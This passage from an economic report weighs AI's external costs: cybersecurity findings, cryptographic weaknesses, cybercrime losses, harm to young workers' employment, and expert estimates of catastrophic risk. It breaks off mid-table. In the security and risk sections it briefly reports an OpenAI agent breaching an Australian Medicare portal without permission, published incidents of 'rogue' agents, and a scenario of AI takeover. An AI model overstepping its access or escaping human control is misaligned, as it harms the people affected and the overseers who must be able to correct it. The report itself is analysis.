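Even if attackers use a steady share of published flaws, the number they use rises as the total grows. If the 1.4 percent applies to all 100,000 flaws, attackers have used about 1,400 of them. If the 1.9 percent applies to all of 2025, they used about 900 that year, so the number has risen by roughly half. Other counts show smaller increases. The US government's list of flaws with confirmed attacks grew 37 percent faster than a year earlier, while published flaws rose 105 percent, according to Cisco Talos research described in Hinton's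 *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026). For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck (2026) counted about 200 flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication, in line with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024.

All of these increases are well below the doubling in published flaws, which suggests that most of the new discoveries have reached defenders without helping criminals much. Flaws found with AI do not seem unusually dangerous either. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for other flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

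These counts leave out flaws that attackers have found with AI and kept secret. They also don't measure the number of victims, which could range from one company to thousands for a single flaw. The figures are therefore better evidence that publishing flaws has not caused a wave of attacks than that AI has made people safer.

Microsoft, a well-funded defender, published about 100 repairs a month before June 2026, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had already used only one of the flaws repaired in October. Microsoft has a commercial reason to make these repairs, but they also protect people who never bought its software, such as patients whose hospital runs Windows.

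Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. If new code contains fewer flaws, the gain to defenders could last, while the extra work of installing so many repairs would be temporary. Software is a favorable case, however, because a repair can reach millions of computers within days, much faster than defenses against a biological weapon would spread.

### Who pays for the repairs

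Much of the internet runs on open-source software, which anyone can use for free and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos model. On one academic test, language models found fewer than 20 percent of flaws at the start of 2025 and more than 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Finding flaws has become easy, but somebody still has to check each report and write the fix.

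The public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps shows how far this work had got by November 2:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that AI found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired after the report | 629 |

Critics cite a lower number of repairs than 629. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's ledger, a separate list of individual findings, marks only 217 as fixed. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) says that the ledger lists another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) finds that the 629 repairs include the 217. The 629 figure covers every flaw for which maintainers have published a repair, whether or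 not they answered the report, so it better measures how many flaws have been fixed.

Progress is slow even by that measure. In May, Openwall (2026) quoted the dashboard as showing 1,596 reports and 97 repairs. Since then, maintainers have received about 650 reports and made about 100 repairs a month. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived. However, the share of reports that led to a repair has doubled from 6 to 12 percent, and some of the remaining reports need no repair.

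Much of the burden on maintainers is deciding which reports need no repair. More than 3,200 of the 5,087 reports went to them without outside review. Anthropic says 94.2 percent of the findings that outside firms reviewed were real. But its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix, so it overstates how many findings are useful to them.

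Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program curl, had assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic by early November. Nineteen described no security flaw, and six described minor ones. If each of the 34 reports takes four hours to check and the maintainer's time is worth $100 an hour, checking them all costs $13,600, or about $2,300 for each minor flaw found so far. Finding the flaws may be well worth that to curl's users, but the maintainer does the work. In October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low and medium severity because so many were arriving from all sources.

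The burden is only partly external, because Anthropic sent the unreviewed reports to projects that had asked for them, and it scans those projects for free. A maintainer who agrees presumably expects this to be worth the time. But one who declines still has to deal with reports from other people with AI tools, and may face more attacks if criminals have them too.

One remedy is to make people who find flaws do more of the checking. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted service that checks every finding before reporting it, and says that maintainers have repaired 80 percent of the 120 flaws it has reported. This moves some of the work back to those who chose to search, though it also means fewer searches. Alternatively, AI companies could pay maintainers for their time. Governments also have a reason to contribute, because secure open-source software is a public good.

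Both sides in the argument over Glasswing have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check. The dashboard also leaves out most of the possible benefits, since companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without reporting to it. Anthropic gives a few examples, including a bank that used Mythos to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, but readers cannot work out the total benefit from them.

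### Weaknesses in cryptography

In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model and one researcher found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys, and finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each lost bit halves the work an attacker must do, so halving the strength cuts that work by far more than half.

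HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so the discovery put no one at risk, and it may have saved future users from building on a weak standard. Anthropic could not have charged those users for the benefit, so this is one of the clearest external benefits that AI security research has produced.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government but did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography.

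On December 2, three US agencies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a notice it issued alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true if an attack is possible but expensive, which would put a government's secrets at more risk than a shopper's card number. Outsiders cannot tell whether that is the case. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reads the joint statement as strong evidence against an imminent collapse of encryption.

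AI did not create the weaknesses, which are mathematical and have always existed. For companies that must now switch sooner, the external cost comes mainly from hurrying. Suppose a company expected to spend $1 million on the new standards in 2031 and must now spend it in 2027. At a discount rate of 5 percent, moving the expense forward costs about $177,000 in 2027 terms, plus whatever the rush adds. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Smaller organizations may find that harder, and switching later cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

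Whether the research was worthwhile depends on who else would have found the weaknesses, and when. If a hostile government already knew about them or would soon have found them, the warning is very valuable. If nobody else would have found them for twenty years, the research has mostly created a secret that could leak. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which is plausible, since two companies found weaknesses separately within months. But the companies now hold information whose theft could harm people worldwide, and like the clinic they have too little reason to guard it.

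### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, can also cause unintended harm. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

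Neither the Australian government nor the people Medicare covers had agreed to let the agent into the portal. The direct harm was minor, so a rule that made OpenAI pay only for actual damage would have cost it little. Such a rule might still work over many incidents, if the occasional serious one led to a large payment. But victims can claim compensation only if they find out what happened and who was responsible.

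The delay in reporting could have cost more than the breach. Suppose that each month the portal's weakness stayed open, there was a 1 percent chance that criminals would use it to do $50 million of damage. A three-month delay would then have an expected cost of $1.5 million. The company that runs an agent can often learn of a breach before the victim does, so a duty to report quickly would cost little compared with the harm it could prevent.

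By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Estimating how common such incidents are would also require a count of the tasks that agents completed safely, and OpenAI cannot be fairly compared with companies that publish nothing. If disclosure brings only bad publicity, companies have a reason to look less carefully for incidents, which is another argument for making disclosure compulsory. The incidents are also relevant to whether people can keep control of more capable systems, but the known damage to outsiders has been small so far.

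### What cybercrime costs and how much of it involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the best official figure for reported losses in the United States. People and businesses reported losing $20.9 billion in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024. About 85 percent of the losses came from fraud, including $8.6 billion from fake investments.

For 2025, the FBI also counted 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3 percent of total losses. This is the closest thing to an official estimate of AI's share, but it is a weak one. The count includes any complaint that refers to AI, so it could include someone who lost money to a fake AI trading program even if the criminals used no AI themselves. It can also miss cases, because many victims do not know that a computer wrote the messages they received or imitated a voice. The FBI says this is true of investment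 fraud.

The average complaint that mentions AI involves a loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. This might suggest that AI makes fraud twice as damaging, but most of the gap comes from the mix of crimes:

| Type of complaint | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Everything else | $13,100 | $14,500 |
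| Total | $20,700 | $39,900 |

Investment fraud makes up 19 percent of the complaints that mention AI but only 7 percent of all complaints. Within each group, the complaints that mention AI involve losses only 11 to 22 percent higher than those that don't. Even that difference may not be due to AI, since people who lose more money may describe what happened in more detail and so be more likely to mention AI.

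No one has measured the external cost of AI, meaning the losses that would not have happened without it. Based on reported losses, it could be anywhere from zero, if criminals would have stolen the whole $893 million by older methods, to about $4.3 billion, if AI caused the entire increase between 2024 and 2025. Neither extreme is likely, and the true cost could exceed this range because many victims never report a crime. For comparison, Muller's figures imply that AI's electricity use causes about $3.7 billion of pollution damage a year.

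The FBI's total is also a poor measure of attacks on software. Ransomware, which locks an organization's computers until it pays, accounts for only $32 million of the reported losses. That figure normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help, and some victims report no loss. A hospital that shuts its emergency department for a week could therefore add nothing to the total. Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and those reported no losses, so the complaints provide little evidence about AI's role in such attacks.

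Money stolen through fraud still exists, but benefit-cost studies usually give no weight to the thief's gain. Even if they counted it, fraud would still waste resources, because criminals spend time on it instead of useful work and their targets spend money on protection. The FBI says that organized groups in Southeast Asia, which run most of the large cryptocurrency investment scams, force victims of human trafficking to work for them. AI could reduce the demand for this forced labor while increasing the number of people the groups can cheat.

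### When one country's security threatens another's

A company that secures its own software usually makes others a little safer, but a state that improves its weapons can make its rivals less safe. Suppose two rival states can each spend $50 billion on military AI. If only one builds it, that state gains an advantage worth $80 billion and its rival loses the same amount of security. If both build it, the advantages cancel. The table shows the net result for the first state.

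| First state's choice | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build | $0 | −$80 billion |
| Build | +$30 billion | −$50 billion |

Building is better for the first state whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival. Both therefore build, and each ends up $50 billion worse off than if neither had. A national government can tax a factory for its smoke, but no authority can tax the United States or China for making the other less secure, so the two states have to reach an agreement that lets each check whether the other is complying.

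In the example, military AI only shifts the advantage from one state to the other. But AI that helps a state protect its own power grid could make that state safer without threatening anyone. Allies can also benefit from a state's strength without paying for it. The discovery of the cryptographic weaknesses makes other countries safer if the US government uses it to speed up repairs everywhere, but less safe if the government first uses it to read their messages.

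The United States and China began to discuss these dangers in autumn 2026. After a summit in September, the US government announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

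US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. Such a promise would be hard to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. It would also leave both states free to build more capable systems, so it would not change the choice in the table.

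The incident channel is more modest but easier to sustain, since both governments benefit if one can explain that an AI agent's intrusion was an accident. If a mistaken retaliation would cost the two countries $100 billion and the channel lowers the yearly chance of one by 0.1 percentage points, the channel is worth $100 million a year, far more than it would cost to run. It can work even if neither side trusts the other enough to limit its own weapons, but only if each reports incidents much faster than the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach.

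## How much harm to workers can be measured so far

Payroll records up to June 2026 show no sign that AI has put large numbers of Americans out of work. They do show employers hiring fewer young people for office jobs whose tasks AI does well, but economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused. Researchers know more about how much losing a job harms workers, because they have followed people for decades after earlier layoffs.

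### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these firms, which together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could take over or speed up. They compared employment in June 2026 with that in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

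Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace:

gap = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19 percent

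In July 2025 the gap was 15 percent. There was no comparable gap among older workers, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. Young people in exposed jobs have not been leaving or losing them more often than before, but firms have hired fewer young people into those jobs. Most of the people affected were never hired, so layoff counts do not include them.

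Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. For the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in use where AI does the task. Use that helps people had no clear link with young workers' employment and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. This is the study's best evidence that AI plays a part, because higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce the same pattern.

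The 19 percent is a gap between young people's employment in exposed jobs and in other jobs, so it can grow even if nobody is out of work. Suppose 100 young people would have taken exposed jobs and 100 would have taken other jobs, but five would-be programmers become electricians. The groups now number 95 and 105, a gap of almost 10 percent, and everyone is employed. Something like this has happened at the ADP firms, where total employment of 22 to 25 year olds fell by only about 2 percent. Employment in every older age group grew, however.

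### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present the gap as an estimate of AI's effect, and they list several reasons for caution. The most important is education. Employment growth for young workers was 18 points lower in the most exposed group than in the least exposed, but only 9 points lower after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the 9-point figure is the better estimate. But AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect.

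The timing also makes it hard to attribute the harm to AI. Jobs exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points relative to other jobs. They have since lost about 30 points, the first 13 of them before ChatGPT appeared. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT, and he suspects the cause is remote work instead. An analysis by the New York Fed, part of the US central bank, found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do from home.

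Remote work probably explains only part of the gap. Adjusting for it lowers the gap from 18 points to about 15, and young people's employment has also grown more slowly in exposed on-site jobs, such as bank teller and receptionist. An end to the pandemic boom would explain the first 13 points of the decline but not the 17 that followed. Two other economists, Lambert and Schindler, used online profiles and job postings and found that remote work played a much larger role, so its estimated effect depends partly on the data.

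National figures raise more doubt. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They disagree about education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in others. Neither source is clearly right, because ADP's records overrepresent large firms and a change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration affects the survey's totals. The evidence of a decline is strong for private offices but weak for the economy as a whole.

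These differences greatly change the estimated number of people affected. Suppose 10 million Americans aged 22 to 25 had full-time jobs in November 2022, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups, the same share as at the ADP firms. A 19 percent gap would then mean about 1.2 million fewer young people in exposed jobs than if employment there had kept pace. If education accounts for half of the gap, the number falls to about 600,000. If the true gap is a sixth of ADP's, as the national survey suggests, it is about 200,000. Many of these people have found other work.

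### What has happened to unemployment

In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026), the Cleveland Fed economist Kaymak finds that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs but are not leaving their existing ones faster, which fits the fall in hiring at the ADP firms.

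In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso report that the rate at which unemployed people find work has fallen most for those with stable work histories, and that the fall has been larger in occupations highly exposed to AI. In past slowdowns, the rates for people with stable and less stable histories fell together, so something other than an ordinary slowdown seems to be involved.

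Borovičková and Macaluso calculate in *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026) that workers in occupations less exposed to AI account for about half of the slowdown in leaving unemployment since mid-2023. People with stable histories in exposed occupations account for at most a third, because they make up a small share of the unemployed. Even if AI caused the whole slowdown for that group, most of the difficulty in finding work would have other causes. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) also shows that long-term unemployment is more common than before the pandemic in most age and education groups, including many that have little to do with AI.

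*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates, a group many people expected AI to affect. The study used the Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, to track people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, it compared June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers. Unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this wider measure also showed no significant increase in 2026.

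The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not the cause. That conclusion goes too far, because receptionists and bookkeeping clerks often have no degree and their work is highly exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that in occupations with few graduates, employment of young workers grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed.

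### Why the studies differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what each one counts. The table shows how each measure counts a person who would once have quickly found a job exposed to AI.

| What happens instead | Employment in exposed jobs (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Unemployment of recent graduates (Fairlie and Wu) | Unemployment by occupation (Kaymak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A graduate takes a job in a shop | Lower | No change | No change |
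| A graduate who has never worked looks for a job | Lower | Higher | Missed |
| A graduate wants a job but is not searching | Lower | Higher in the wider measure only | Missed |
| A graduate stays at university | Lower | Missed | Missed |
| An office worker of 40 loses a job and searches for longer | Lower for that age group | Missed | Higher |

The third measure misses new graduates because the Current Population Survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. Someone who waited tables during college and now wants to be an analyst counts as an unemployed waiter. This matters because the Dallas Fed finds that the fall in young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs comes mostly from fewer people moving straight from outside the workforce into a job, rather than from layoffs or unemployed people taking longer to find work.

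Hiring into exposed jobs can fall sharply while the unemployment rate stays almost flat. Suppose 60 of every 100 graduates used to start in exposed jobs and now only 50 do. Of the other ten, seven take different work, two stay at university and one is unemployed. Graduate hiring into exposed jobs falls by 17 percent, while graduate unemployment rises by about one percentage point.

A survey could easily miss that one-point difference. If it reached 1,500 recent graduates each summer and about 6 percent were unemployed, chance alone could shift the difference between two summers by up to 1.7 percentage points in either direction. Fairlie and Wu also compare 2026 with the four summers before it. If AI had been gradually reducing hiring since 2023, that baseline would already include part of the effect. Their result is good evidence against a sudden wave of graduate unemployment in 2026, but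 weaker evidence against a slow loss of good first jobs.

### The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs

The largest published estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. They projected white-collar employment to the present from its growth between 2005 and 2019, then compared the projection with the actual number of jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that there are about 31.9 million jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the projected total of about 33.4 million.

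A small change in the assumed trend would remove most of this gap. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, projected employment after seven years would be about 1.15 million lower, and only 350,000 jobs would be missing. Slower growth is plausible for several reasons, including two the researchers mention, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

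Measured without such a projection, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. This contrast does not show what caused the fall. The 1.5 million figure is safer to treat as an upper limit on AI's effect on these jobs so far than as an estimate of it.

### Why 2027 may not resemble these figures

The Remote Labor Index measures what work AI could replace, whether or not employers use it yet. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents complete freelance projects that people had already done for pay, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the results. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. The record later rose to about 4 percent, then to 16.1 percent in July 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in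 *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model.

The ADP records end in June 2026, and for nearly all of the period covered, the best AI could complete fewer than one in twenty of these projects. Any effect in the records therefore comes from much weaker systems than employers can now buy. The 240 projects include architectural drawings, video animation and data analysis. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and their average value was about $600. The July test allowed the winning model up to $150 per project, so a client could save a lot of money whenever the result was good enough.

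AI that can complete 41 percent of projects does not necessarily replace 41 percent of workers. Someone still has to find out what the client wants, notice when the result is wrong and do the parts of the job that AI cannot. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own everyday work, such as graphic design and planning research. In October 2026 the best models met about 65 percent of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models reached the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

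Demand for workers can also change as AI's abilities improve. The people whose projects make up the index came from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study with Upwork, reports that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours of work. Both companies have an interest in that finding, and it does not show whether freelancers as a whole are earning more. But firms are adopting AI quickly enough for its abilities to matter soon. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of surveyed firms in Texas used AI in May 2026, up from 40 percent two years earlier.

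### What a lost job costs the worker

Since nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate, the most useful figure is the cost to each worker who loses one. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Over the next 20 years, the men lost an average of 1.4 years of previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent, with future losses discounted at 5 percent a year.

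For workers who earn $80,000 a year, two cases show the range:

- 1 million workers in good times: 1,000,000 × $80,000 × 1.4 = $112 billion
- 10 million workers in a slump: 10,000,000 × $80,000 × 2.8 = $2.24 trillion

Ten times as many workers together lose twenty times as much, because each has more trouble finding another good job. The $112 billion, spread over 20 years, is about 30 times the yearly pollution damage from AI's electricity use. The second case would be worse than the financial crisis, when 6.9 million Americans were laid off between 2007 and 2009 from jobs they had held for at least three years.

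These costs do not apply to every lost job. The men in the study were 50 or younger, had worked for the same employer for at least three years, and lost their jobs when a firm with 50 or more employees shrank by at least 30 percent. Davis and von Wachter stress that many job losses, perhaps most, cause little hardship. There were about 9 million layoffs per quarter in 2011, and assuming that each one cost the worker 1.4 years of pay would greatly overstate the harm.

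On the other hand, AI could make layoffs more harmful. A bookkeeper whose employer closed in 1995 could look for bookkeeping work at another firm. If AI can do that work at every firm, the same person has to change occupation and may lose the value of years of experience, even when unemployment is low. The figure of 1.4 years could then be too low.

The estimate could also be too large for the young people who have borne most of the measured effect so far, because they have not yet built long careers. A graduate who starts a $50,000-a-year job six months late directly loses $25,000. Across the rough range of 200,000 to 1.2 million young people, that would total $5 billion to $30 billion. People who quickly took other work lost less, but those who started in a worse job may earn less for years.

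### Deaths after a layoff

Losing a job can also shorten a worker's life. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the employment records of Pennsylvania workers in the 1970s and 1980s to death records up to 2006. For men who had been with their employer a long time, the death rate in the year after displacement was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. Twenty years later it was still 10 to 15 percent higher.

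If 1 million such workers were displaced and 1 in 400 of them would normally die in a year, the increase would mean 1,250 to 2,500 extra deaths in the first year alone. At $10 million per life, those deaths would add $12.5 billion to $25 billion to the $112 billion in lost earnings.

Over a lifetime the loss could be much larger. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that if the higher death rates lasted, a worker displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. If a life with 40 years left is worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, and the loss would be $250,000 to $375,000. Because most of the lost time comes decades later, discounting at 5 percent, as for the earnings, lowers the loss to roughly $80,000 to $125,000. That is about as much as the $112,000 of lost pay, so an estimate based only on wages could miss half the harm.

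These results may not apply to layoffs caused by AI. Many of these men lost their jobs in a declining industrial region during a deep recession, and an office worker in a growing city may cope better. The study also doesn't cover people who were never hired. But even an effect a quarter as large would add substantially to the cost of each layoff.

### The part that falls on other people

Most of the lost earnings are a private loss to the worker, and some are a transfer, because the employer or its customers gain what the worker loses. The government's losses are easier to classify as external, since other taxpayers must cover them. The table divides the cost for a worker who earned $80,000. The assumptions are payroll taxes of 15.3 percent, split equally between worker and employer; a 12 percent income tax on the lost pay; and unemployment benefits of $400 a week for 26 weeks in good times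 and 52 weeks in a slump.

| Who bears the cost | Good times | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| The worker, after taxes and benefits | $80,000 | $159,000 |
| Taxpayers, through lost tax | $31,000 | $61,000 |
| Taxpayers, through benefits | $10,000 | $21,000 |
| Total | $121,000 | $241,000 |

The totals exceed the lost earnings because they include the employer's share of payroll tax. Under these assumptions taxpayers bear about a third of the cost, or $41 billion for 1 million workers in good times and $820 billion for 10 million in a slump. Tax on the employer's extra profit would offset part of this. The offset is smaller if more of the saving goes to customers through lower prices, because the government does not tax that share as profit.

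Job loss also harms workers' families and neighbors in ways that budgets don't record. Children are more likely to repeat a grade in the years after a parent who supports the family loses work, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *The Human Downsides of Job Loss in Good Times and Bad*. Average school test scores also fall after large layoffs in the community, which suggests that layoffs harm even children whose own parents kept their jobs. In Canada, children who were 11 to 14 when their fathers lost a job earned 9 percent less as young adults than their peers.

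If that difference lasted for a 40-year career at $50,000 a year, starting ten years after the layoff, it would cost each child about $47,000 at a 5 percent discount rate. That is more than the $41,000 that taxpayers lose in good times. The figure depends on a single Canadian result and assumes that the children never catch up. It also applies mainly to mid-career workers, who have so far kept their jobs, because young people looking for a first office job seldom have teenage children. The harm to families would become much larger if AI began to displace the parents of teenagers.

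## How likely an AI catastrophe is, and how far the estimates can be trusted

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates of the chance that AI will end or permanently cripple humanity. They range from less than 0.01 percent, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. There has been no AI catastrophe so far, so the evidence consists of people's judgments, tests of what AI systems can do, and arguments about how a disaster could happen.

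People disagree partly because they are estimating different things. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread harm, such as several million deaths, and an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. An epidemic that killed 5 million people would be catastrophic but not existential.

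### Who would bear the cost

A terrorist group or a hostile state could use AI to help make a weapon. Biological weapons cause the most concern because a contagious disease can kill people far from where someone releases it. In economic terms, the harm to the people infected is external, although Chin classes the harm from such weapons as "internalized", meaning that it stays mostly with those directly involved.

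AI systems could also cause a catastrophe without a human attacker. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described an AI takeover in a November 2026 lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). In his scenario, AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. The harm would fall on everyone, including the staff and shareholders of the company that built the AI.

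People could also lose their influence gradually. Governments and companies now need people to work, pay taxes, buy things and serve in armies, which gives ordinary people some power over them. If AI did most of this, strikes and elections might matter less, even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their warning that it could emerge from many social systems "each individually moving away from human influence and control". The AI's owners might gain a great deal, at least at first, so part of the harm would be a transfer to them, although the loss of people's say in government has no market price.

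For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts who is most vulnerable to 24 risks from AI and who is most responsible for dealing with them. The experts rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and companies that supply computing power as among the least. They rated the developers of general-purpose AI and governments as the most responsible. Saeri and colleagues point out that in aviation and medicines, too, the people most vulnerable are not those most responsible, but strict standards and liability in those industries give the responsible parties a reason to act.

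### What experts and forecasters estimate

The best-known survey, now mostly of historical interest, is the one Katja Grace and colleagues conducted of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. About half of them answered a question on the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. Other researchers in the survey were asked only about such disasters caused by human inability to control AI, and their median was 10 percent. That is twice the median for the broader question, even though the broader question includes these disasters and so its probability cannot be lower.

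In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each risk in their own field would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. Assuming companies and governments add no new safeguards, the average estimate was 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, about 17 percent for AI that pursues the wrong goals, and 18 percent for concentration of power. With cost-effective safeguards, the averages fell to 12, 9 and 11 percent.

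These figures use a broad definition of catastrophe, which includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to, for example, democracy. At $10 million per life, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the threshold for deaths. An expert who expects a very expensive cyberattack could therefore give a high estimate without expecting anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates as if the risks were independent, because the same event could count under several risks. Combining them this way would imply an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, since 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of at least 10 percent.

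The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting studies, set a much higher threshold in its latest survey. It asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years, or about 800 million people. The experts on its panel gave these median estimates in May and June 2026:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
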